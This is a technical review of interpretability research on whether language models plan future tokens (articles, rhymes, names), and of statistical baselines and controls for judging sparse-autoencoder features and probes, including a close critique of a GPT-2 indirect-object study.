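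The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" illustrates the difference between the two conditions. A model may already represent "Austin" at "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would satisfy the first condition. It would satisfy the second only if the representation also helped produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

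They tested both conditions on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The main task used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". All five models got more than 80% of the "a" cases right, but only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and the two smallest always wrote "a".

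The smaller models' failures don't seem to come from an inability to find the answer. In a second task, the prompt described some animals leaving, and the model had to continue "Now there" with "is" or "are" and the number of animals that remained. The small models got the number right but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

In the GPT-2 Large experiment, researchers found a neuron that promotes "an", but they did not find what makes "an" necessary. Hanna and Ameisen found a likely cause in Qwen-3, where features for "accountant" were active at "is", before the article, and activated other features that promote "an".

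To test these features across the dataset, the researchers selected them automatically. A feature counted if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned noun (or its first letters) or fired on that noun in at least five of its ten strongest passages. They then made two changes:

- Where the model had chosen the right article, they set the planning features to zero. The probability of the right article fell, but only when it was "an".
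- Where the model had chosen the wrong article, they raised the planning features to five times their normal activation. The probability of "an" rose sharply where "an" was right, including in the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. Cases that needed "a" barely changed.

For comparison, they also zeroed and amplified equal numbers of randomly chosen features that were active on the same token. Zeroing these features occasionally did some harm, but amplifying them did not help.

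The difference between "a" and "an" probably arises because "a" is the default. A model needs information about the coming noun mainly to override that default. A removal test can therefore miss a planning feature if researchers use only prompts where the most common word is also correct.

The middle-sized models seem to have part of the mechanism. When the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models wrongly wrote "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly wrote "an". The 14-billion-parameter model had many active in both cases. In a Spanish version of the task, with "el" and "la", few planning features were active, and changing them had little effect.

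### Whether "accountant" merely points towards "an"

A simpler explanation for these results is that the "accountant" feature's output direction might happen to point towards "an". Combined with the model's general tendency to write an article, that would be enough to produce "an" without any later step that matches the article to the noun.

To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features again but froze the model's other features at their original values. The change could still affect the logits directly, but it could no longer activate the features that promote "an".

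Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit of "an" starts 1.5 below that of "a". Amplifying the "accountant" feature raises "an" relative to "a" by 0.4 directly, and by another 2.4 by activating a later feature that promotes "an". The logit of "an" then ends up 1.3 above that of "a", but it stays 1.1 below if researchers freeze the later feature. If the "accountant" feature had only a direct effect, freezing the later feature would make no difference.

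In the experiment, freezing made a large difference. Removing the planning features did less harm than it did without freezing, and amplifying them lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. The direct effect therefore can't explain the original result.

The answer was less clear in Chinese, where a number and its noun need a measure word between them, somewhat like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". Across ten sentences, swapping the planning features of one noun for those of another produced the second noun's measure word in up to 52% of cases. Freezing later features cut the effect by about half, so some of the planning features seem to promote the measure word directly.

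Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit spanning two tokens. It would then write "an" because the planned unit starts with that word, without working back from the noun. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also choose "is" before "1" in "there is 1 dog left", where a fixed unit is much less plausible.

When the researchers gave models the wrong article, the best ones still wrote the intended noun 30% to 40% of the time. This also counts against the objection, because it shows that the noun doesn't depend entirely on its usual article. But when the researchers amplified planning features in unrelated stories, models often wrote the planned noun and seldom put "a" or "an" before it. The features seem to control the article mainly when the prompt already calls for one.

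In the "is" example, a model could work out that the answer is singular without representing the number 1. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested this on Gemma 3 27B with questions whose answer was 1 or 3. They calculated the average difference between the activations for the two answers and added it at the question mark, several tokens before the answer.

On one question whose answer was 3, this made the model write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers instead typed "is" into the prompt, the model never answered "1", so the verb alone did not cause the change in the answer. This result was unusually strong. Across all the test questions, steering from 3 to 1 changed the verb 9.4% of the time and the answer 9.0%. Steering from 1 to 3 changed the verb 52.8% of the time but never the answer, which suggests that the verb's grammatical number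 can change separately from the planned answer.

### Couplets in open models

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning when Qwen-3 models completed couplets. The largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, but it seemed to begin most second lines without having selected a particular ending. Near the end of the line, certain features caused attention heads to attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound.

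When the researchers suppressed the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line and strengthened another rhyme's, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the condition for forward planning. To test backward planning, they removed the last word from the original line and from the line written under steering, then had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for each, so the words written under steering did not make that rhyme any more likely.

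Researchers found a few features in the larger models that promote a specific word shortly before it appears. In a story about a girl who saw a cat, amplifying the feature for "night" made the model write that she saw a cat "in the night". But even in the best model, only about 10% of attempts to steer the text this way produced coherent text that contained the word and had adapted to fit it.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They also steered the rhyme at the end of the first line, but they tested backward planning differently. They deleted the whole first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word without steering. Models supplied the new rhyme more often than chance, and about as often as they restored the original rhyme in lines written without steering. The earlier words in the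 steered second lines therefore led up to the new rhyme.

This test is probably more sensitive than the one by Hanna and Ameisen, who left both the first line and the steering in place, which could pull the model towards a rhyme whatever the rest of the second line contained. But preparing for a sound is easier than preparing for a particular word, and with a name, the particular word matters. When Maar and colleagues tried to make the model end a line with "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, the word's probability changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

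Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but this is weak evidence of a plan. That word determines the rhyme, so steering there may only make the model treat the line as if it ended differently. This case resembles that of a feature that records an earlier "Mary". Steering at the newline is more informative because the newline has no sound of its own, and steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

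The behavior of feature 5862, an SAE feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, is consistent with predicting a rhyme several tokens ahead. The feature fires on words that rhyme with "night". It also fires on the newline after a first line ending in that rhyme, but not on the newline after the second line, when no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B fires on the rhyming words but not on the newline.

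Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what probes can decode at the newline with what the model uses there. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, probes predicted a couplet's coming rhyme much better from the newline than from the tokens just after it. In ordinary text, probes did no better than word frequencies at predicting a token eight places ahead, which is about how far away the rhyme was. The couplet result therefore doesn't reflect a general ability of probes to predict tokens that far ahead.

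The researchers then replaced the activations in one prompt with those from a second prompt with a different rhyme, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the model used the second prompt's rhyme when they replaced the activations in all layers at one position.

| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the newline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
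| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

The probe found information about the rhyme at the newline in both Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, but these models hardly used it and still took the rhyme from the rhyme word itself. Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the newline, and five attention heads carried most of the information there. Patching only the signal those heads pass from the rhyme word to the newline changed the rhyme 57% of the time, while patching random sets of heads had no effect. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is too large to result from the small sample.

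### Features with delayed effects

These experiments all start with a word or sound that the researcher already has in mind. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, measure whether a feature acts mainly on the next token or on later ones, whatever those tokens are. They remove the feature at position $i$ and compare the model's predictions with and without it. If $d_j$ is the change in the predicted probabilities for the token at position $j$, the measure is

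$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

For example, if removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.2 and later predictions by a total of 0.6, $Q$ is 0.6/0.2 = 3. Both runs use the same text, so a delayed effect must pass through the model's activations and can't come from different words along the way.

The researchers calculated $Q$ for 14,565 SAE features in layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, using a window of ten tokens after each feature's strongest activation. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more likely to have very high or very low values of $Q$. For these features, one standard deviation corresponded to a factor of about 5 in $Q$, compared with about 3.4 for the others.

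Rofin and colleagues then asked whether features with delayed effects are the ones that make future words decodable. They trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one, and checked which feature directions it relied on. The map tended to rely less on features with a high $Q$. They take this as strong evidence for what Wu, Morris and Levine called the breadcrumbs hypothesis, that future words are decodable because the features that help predict the next token also happen to be useful for predicting later ones.

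This is a good reason to distrust probes, but it's weaker evidence against planning. The correlation covers thousands of features on general text, where occasions to plan may be rare, and a few planning features would hardly affect it. Delayed effects also matter in training. When the researchers trained tiny models on children's stories and blocked the training signal that rewards a position for helping later ones, the average prediction error rose from 2.53 to 3.29, though the models still learned simple grammar.

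A high $Q$ doesn't show which word a feature affects. A feature that tracks an open bracket could have a large delayed effect without predicting any name.

### Testing "Mary" from a distance

To adapt this measure to the feature that fires at "gave", researchers could remove the feature, keep "a drink to" fixed, and measure the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" at "to". A drop would show that the feature contributes to the later name through the model's activations. In GPT-2 small, there may well be no drop even if a probe can decode "Mary" at "gave". The name mover heads attend directly to the earlier "Mary" in the text, much as Qwen3 and Llama attend to the rhyme word, so the model can predict the name without a copy of it at "gave".

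Ordinary IOI prompts also can't show backward planning, because "a drink to" works with any name. Researchers would need a sentence where a word before the name depends on it. For example, after a text that mentions only John and Mary, the model might have to continue "The person John heard was a" with "woman called Mary". If a feature active at "a" represents "Mary", removing it should make both "woman" and the later "Mary" less likely.

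Even then, the feature might represent only that the person is a woman, just as a feature for "singular" could produce "is" without representing the number 1. Replacing the feature with one for "Susan" would help show whether it represents a particular name. If so, the model should still write "woman" but then favour "Susan" over "Mary".

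## Comparison with random features and chance

To swap a "Mary" feature for a "Susan" feature, researchers first have to find both, usually by searching a whole dictionary of features for the ones that score highest. Some feature will always score highest, even if none has anything to do with "Mary", so researchers need to know how high the top score would be by chance.

### Lucky matches in a large dictionary

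SAEs trained on GPT-2 small often have 24,576 features. Suppose a researcher tests each feature for an association with "Mary" and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. If no feature has a real association, about 1,229 will still pass (0.05 × 24,576). If 20 features have a real association and all of them pass, they make up only about 1.6% of the features that pass.

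When researchers search many features for the one that best matches the answer, chance alone can produce a correlation that looks meaningful. On 100 prompts, an unrelated feature's activation typically has a correlation of about 0.1 with the answer, positive or negative, but the highest correlation among 24,576 unrelated features would be roughly 0.4.

The projection check has the same problem. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, but the best match for "Mary" among 24,576 random directions would reach about 0.15. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derives such a baseline mathematically to test whether SAEs trained from different random starts learn the same directions. In a toy model with 128 dimensions, the average best match between two SAEs eventually reached 0.73, but two random dictionaries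 would score about 0.30. The match kept improving for more than 1,000 passes through the data, although reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th.

### Correcting for the search

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here, a feature would pass only if chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than about twice in a million tries (0.05/24,576). This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it can miss features whose associations are real but weak.

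The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted features. It sorts the $m$ p-values (the probability of a result at least this strong by luck) from smallest to largest. It then finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and accepts the first $k$ features, where $q$ is the tolerated share. With $q = 0.1$, the 20th feature needs a p-value below about 0.00008, which is 40 times as lenient as Bonferroni.

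The usual guarantee for this procedure doesn't cover every kind of correlation between features. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, instead pairs each feature with a synthetic one called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features but no information about the label. A classifier then receives all the features and knockoffs, and each feature's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. An irrelevant feature's score is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many large positive scores are due to luck.

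Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active features in an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. With a target of 10% false positives, 129 features passed. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can also fail because its association is weak or because another feature has the same information. The guarantee is only approximate here too, because the twins came from a bell-curve model of the activations, which fits poorly when SAE features are often exactly zero.

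Researchers can avoid much of this by choosing the feature on one set of prompts and testing it on another. A correlation of 0.4 that arose by chance would fall to around zero on the new prompts, and a single test on them needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The new prompts should also use new sentence templates, because otherwise a feature that responds to the phrase "gave a drink to" could pass both times.

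Even a real association doesn't show that a feature affects the output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected features on 7,063 prompts, with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, and measured their effects on another 1,755 prompts. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 34.9%. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, so that feature had been lowering it. The researchers picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but the general result is similar. When removing a feature had any effect, the model's gradients correctly predicted the direction of that effect in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with only 17% to 35% for the feature's statistical association with the output.

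### Control tasks for probes

Probes need their own baseline because a flexible probe can learn a task that the model's activations don't represent in any useful sense. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they also trained probes to predict random tags, with each word keeping the same tag wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

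| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

Both probes did equally well on the real task, but the network probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo because that probe can memorise almost any set of tags. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

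*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this method because random tags don't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although another test had shown the opposite. Activations encode which word the model has just read, so success on random tags depends on the activations as well as the probe.

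Newer control tasks often target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

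For "Mary", the equivalent is to shuffle the names only among prompts with the same template. A probe that detects "gave a drink to" would then do equally well on the real and shuffled labels.

### Features from untrained models

Researchers can also run the same analysis on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. They randomised all the weights, randomised all except the token vectors at the model's input and output, or used the model as it was before training. In a separate control, they kept the trained weights but gave each occurrence of a token, such as "Mary", a new random input vector.

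A language model then wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE and scored them, mainly with the fuzzing test on marked tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored clearly lower than the trained version.

One likely reason is that a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. If an activation is a weighted sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$, which has the same coefficients $z$ but new directions. Every "Mary" has the same input vector, so an SAE could still find a feature for the token "Mary" after several layers of random weights.

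Heap and colleagues did find a measure that differed. For each feature, they calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each token $t$ in its strongest passages, and then the entropy of these shares:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "Mary" has an entropy of zero, while one that fires equally on eight names has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the randomised models, it tended to stay low because most features fired on only one or a few tokens.

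Entropy isn't a reliable test for a single feature, though. The control had high entropy throughout, even though its features meant nothing. And the feature in the running example fires at "to", so its entropy could be zero even if it fires only when "Mary" is about to follow.

In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum thread about an early version of the study, one commenter argued that the scores were similar because single-token features are the easiest to label. This seems right and fits the entropy results. The same commenter quoted a similar test from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic's first SAE paper. An SAE trained on a one-layer model with random weights learned features for single tokens such as "span" and "file", but the team could not make much sense of its other features.

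Heap and colleagues' result mainly makes a good label score weaker evidence when the label names a single token. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Researchers can also leave the model intact and randomize part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of features and average number active.

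When all directions were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, one of the three, matched only three directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for each input, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

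So a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features are right. The exact percentages may not apply to language models. Random directions are harder to separate in 100 dimensions than in the 2,304 of Gemma 2 2B because they overlap much more. On the other hand, real features are correlated, unlike the artificial ones.

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three restricted versions. The first had random decoder vectors that never changed. The second could adjust its decoder vectors, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had a random encoder that never changed. The rest of each SAE trained normally.

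The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The editing test swaps features between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

No single baseline achieved all three scores. The table shows BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

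| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder within cosine 0.8 of its start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did badly at editing, while the partly frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but did worse than the frozen one at probing. Across all the models, layers and designs in the main comparison, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 cases for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. TopK lost the advantage it had on artificial data, and its frozen versions were also competitive.

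The partly frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a vector turn by about 37 degrees, so a vector that starts at right angles to the direction for "Mary" can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Chance alone would typically give about 0.02 in 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting vector has practically no chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any given true direction, which rules out a close match but still allows a useful partial one.

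They also tried a limit of 0.95, which allows a turn of only 18 degrees. Editing still scored 0.681 and probing 0.637. But even a turn of 18 degrees can produce a cosine similarity of 0.31 with a direction that was originally at right angles.

The interpretability score depends only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and the encoder still trains freely when the decoder is frozen. This makes the interpretability result less surprising. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

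The editing score has a different weakness. It averages success at changing one attribute and success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. A metric that barely separates a working SAE from a useless one can't show that random features are as good as learned ones. This supports Korznikov and colleagues' more modest conclusion, which criticizes the evaluation methods, not SAEs in general.

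### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers deliberately didn't correct for testing so many spots. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same problem and a deeper one.

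Its simplest example is a BERT model with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Without a correction for multiple tests, several patterns in the activations correlate with whether a review is positive. A correction would remove these. It would not help when a result is far better than guessing but no better than a random network could achieve, so the paper proposes a test for that. Researchers run the whole analysis on the real model to get a score $T$, repeat it on $B$ randomised models to get scores $T_b$, and calculate

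$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 100 randomised models matches the real one, $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applies this test to probes on trained models. For sentiment, probes on every layer of BERT easily beat guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed. For the locations of places, the input vectors of Pythia-160M already explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's later layers did clearly better than random ones.

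Much of the information is already present in the input vectors and remains after a pass through random layers. The comparison measures only how much the trained layers add, so these results don't mean that the other layers lack the information.

More fundamentally, several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. If two pathways can each produce "Mary" on their own, for example, either one looks like a complete explanation. The paper therefore treats an explanation as an estimate from limited data. Researchers should state which questions the explanation is meant to answer, how well it answers them, how uncertain it is and which alternatives remain. For the "Mary" feature, they might report that removing it lowers the name's logit by 0.4 on prompts from a stated set of templates, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.7.

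The paper argues that even if a network implements one particular algorithm, researchers can't just look for it instead of estimating anything, because they still need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from others. This is convincing, although researchers can't use statistics to choose between explanations that make the same predictions in every experiment so far, and need a better experiment for that. The paper also exempts exploratory work, which is reasonable because a lucky match does no harm if researchers treat it as a hypothesis.

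### What a weak average implies for one feature

The average label score can be a poor test of whether features are real, even when no particular feature is false. In an invented example, 80% of real features and 70% of features from a random baseline get a high label score. A high score multiplies the odds that a feature is real by only 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, which raises a 50% chance to 53%. If removing a feature lowers the right name's logit for 40% of real features but only 1% of random ones, passing that test multiplies the odds by 40 and raises a 50% chance to 98%.

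How much a baseline matters depends on the claim. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect traces of fine-tuning in a model. The researchers could still detect the traces when they replaced the SAE with random directions, so they concluded that the detection was not evidence about the SAE's features. *SAE-Audit* (2026), by contrast, reports that SAE features scored higher on interpretability than both neurons and random directions.

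*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) shows why the original model can also be a useful baseline. Researchers trained small models to have particular quirks, such as one about Italian food, and looked for SAE features related to each quirk. On general prompts, only one of twelve models scored above the noise level, and only narrowly (0.062 against 0.057). On prompts chosen to trigger the quirk, even the original model, which had no quirk, scored above the noise level, presumably because the features were responding to the subject of the prompts.

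### Baselines for a single name feature

Each claim about the "Mary" feature needs a different comparison.

| Claim | Suitable baseline |
| --- | --- |
| The feature fires before "Mary" | The best feature in the dictionary after shuffling the names within each template |
| Its direction points towards "Mary" | The best match among the same number of random directions |
| Removing it lowers the name's logit | Removing other features that are about as active on the same prompts |
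| The model had to learn the pattern | The same search in an SAE trained on a randomised copy of the model |
| The SAE had to learn the direction | The same search in an SAE with a fully frozen decoder |

For the first claim, researchers should repeat the whole search after each shuffle. Suppose the best feature has a correlation of 0.80 with the real names, and the best features from 99 shuffles reach at most 0.45. The p-value is then 1/100, and it needs no further correction because every shuffled search also selected the best of 24,576 features. Testing each feature separately against its own shuffles would take at least 491,519 shuffles to reach the Bonferroni threshold.

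The random directions for the projection check should vary in the same way as the SAE's decoder vectors. Token directions in GPT-2 are not spread evenly, so a comparison with directions drawn evenly from the whole space could make an ordinary match look unusual.

The randomised copy is most useful for testing whether the feature only records an earlier "Mary". Random attention heads still mix information from earlier tokens into later positions, so a feature at "to" might detect the name without any training. Researchers can't use this copy to judge the effect of removing a feature, because its predictions are already meaningless.

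The fully frozen decoder is a better comparison than the partly frozen one for a claim about direction, because training can't move its vectors towards "Mary". If the trained feature has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the name and the best frozen feature has 0.15, the size of the dictionary doesn't explain the match.

Researchers can also run the same search for "Susan", "Karen" and other names. If the same feature keeps scoring highest, it probably responds to names in general. If each name has its own feature with a similar score, the result for "Mary" is less likely to be a fluke.

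## Several tests applied to the same name features

Researchers usually apply only one or two of these tests to a feature, but two May 2026 studies of GPT-2 small on the IOI task applied more. Munigety looked for SAE features that predict particular names, while Moghadasi and Ghaderi, in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for features that accompany wrong answers.

### A feature for each name

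Munigety's prompts used 16 names, seven places and seven objects. GPT-2 small preferred the right name on every prompt, with an average logit difference of 3.73. Activation patching at the final "to" identified already known heads. Copying the output of head 9.9 recovered 1.02 of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, while head 9.6 recovered 0.32 and head 10.0 recovered 0.11. Head 10.7 scored -0.54.

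Munigety mistakenly calls head 10.7 a backup head. Wang and colleagues class it as a negative name mover and don't include it among their eight backup heads. The confusion may come from their appendix, where 10.7 starts to favour the right name once the three name movers are removed. In the intact model it suppresses that name, which is consistent with its negative score.

Munigety then trained an SAE with 1,024 features on layer 9 at the final "to", using 2,000 IOI prompts. Each of the 16 names had at least one feature whose average activation was 30 to 52 when the name was the answer and 0 to 7 when it was the distractor. The feature for "Mary" is feature 622, which is a real version of the one in the running example.

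This pattern is good evidence against two explanations of feature 622. If the feature only recorded an earlier "Mary", it should also fire strongly when Mary is the distractor, because the name then occurs twice. If it responded to "gave a drink to", it should fire whatever the answer is. But the pattern doesn't show whether the feature tracks the right name or the name the model favours, because the model never preferred the wrong name. Prompts that repeat the right name could have separated these two possibilities, because GPT-2 small often gets them wrong.

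The SAE also limits the conclusions. Munigety describes it as four times as wide as the model's 768-dimensional activations, but its width is 1,024, only a third more. It was trained only on IOI prompts, so training gave it no basis for representing whether "Mary" in a recipe or a news report resembles "Mary" as an indirect object. It explains 99.7% of the variance, but Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs of the same basic design, also trained on IOI prompts, preserved the model's performance on the task yet worked poorly for changing which name the model predicted.

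### What removing the features changed

Removing one of the ten most selective features lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average, about 18% of the total, on prompts where the corresponding name was the answer. The logit difference hardly changed on other prompts. The features therefore seem to help the model choose the corresponding names, at least on prompts like those in the SAE's training data.

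The unchanged prompts are a weaker control than they seem, because each feature is mostly inactive when its name isn't the answer. Munigety did not remove other features that were equally active on the same prompts.

With the fifteen most selective features removed together, the model still answered 98.4% of prompts correctly. Munigety concludes that the model has redundant ways of finding the name. The experiment is a weak test of this, because each prompt has only one answer and most of the fifteen features are selective for other names. Accuracy was already 98.4% after the first feature was removed and did not change as more were removed.

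The logit difference shows the same problem. It fell from 3.71 to 3.32 after ten removals, a drop of 0.39. The ten features cover ten of the 16 names, and removing each one by itself cost an average of 0.65 in the per-feature results. If every prompt lost only the feature for its own answer, the expected drop would be

$$\frac{10}{16} \times 0.65 \approx 0.41$$

Removing ten features at once therefore did about as much damage as removing the one relevant feature from each prompt. A better test of redundancy would remove every feature that supports the same name. Some redundancy is likely anyway through self-repair, because head 10.0 and most of the backup heads come after layer 9 and can copy the name from the text again.

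### Whether the most selective features matter most

Munigety also compared each feature's effect with its selectivity ratio. This ratio is the feature's average activation when its name is the answer, divided by its average activation when that name is the distractor.

| Name | Selectivity ratio | Drop in logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 |
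| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| James | 14.2 | 0.64 |
| Carol | 13.9 | 0.60 |
| David | 11.3 | 0.56 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

The correlation is -0.56, and Munigety concludes that the most selective features tend to have less causal force. With only ten features, a correlation at least this strong in either direction has a p-value of about 0.09. Munigety did predict the direction in advance, which would justify halving that figure, but the result still depends on three features. Without Sid, Eve and Adam, the correlation among the other seven is +0.49. (Munigety says that these three have the smallest effects, but Dan's is smaller than Adam's.)

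The ratio also exaggerates small differences because it divides by a number near zero. Suppose two features both average 40 when their name is the answer. If their ratios are 321.5 and 8.8, they average 0.12 and 4.5 when their name is the distractor, and both of those values are small compared with 40.

The measured effects also varied between experiments. In a later experiment on the original kind of prompt, removing the "Sid" feature had an effect of 0.85 instead of 0.34, close to that experiment's average of 0.89, so the most selective feature no longer looked unusually weak. The data suggest that ranking features by selectivity is a poor way to find those with the largest effects, but they don't establish that high selectivity is a bad sign.

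### New wording and new names

The most useful result comes from changing the prompts. Munigety first substituted new places and objects, then a new sentence similar to "After John and Mary arrived at the store, it was John who handed a drink to". The last column shows the average drop on prompts where the removed feature's name was the answer.

| Prompts | Logit difference | Recovery from head 9.9 | Drop after removing a feature |
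| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.73 | 1.02 | 0.89 |
| New places and objects | 3.47 | 1.07 | 0.79 |
| New sentence | 3.22 | 0.96 | 0.42 |

All ten features still fired on the new sentence, with average activations of 27 to 44, compared with 28 to 52 before. But the effect of removing them fell by more than half. The drop shrank from 0.92 to 0.74 for "Mary", from 0.78 to 0.18 for "Adam", and from 0.85 to 0.08 for "Sid". A feature can therefore still be a reliable sign of a name after losing most of its influence on the prediction.

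Weaker firing explains only part of the smaller effect on the new sentence. Munigety reports that activation falls by 10% to 20%, which would reduce a drop of 0.89 to between 0.71 and 0.80 if the effect shrank in proportion. The direct effect on the logits should shrink roughly in proportion to activation. Most of the remaining loss probably comes from later components, which may respond less to the feature on the new sentence or compensate more when it is removed. Measuring the direct effect separately would help check this, but Munigety did not project the features onto the vocabulary.

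Munigety also tried eight names that were not in the SAE's training data. The model still got every prompt right, with a logit difference of 3.83. The most active feature was 103 for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, 179 for Lucy and Emma, and 181 for Peter and Paul. None of these three features was among the original ten.

Munigety takes this as a sign that the SAE had also learned more general name features. That is possible, but the SAE was trained on 16 other names and had to represent the new ones with the features it already had. The fact that these three features fire also doesn't show that the model uses them. GPT-2 splits a few of the longer names, such as "Bartholomew", into several tokens, so no single logit measures how strongly it predicts the whole name.

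### Using the features as monitors

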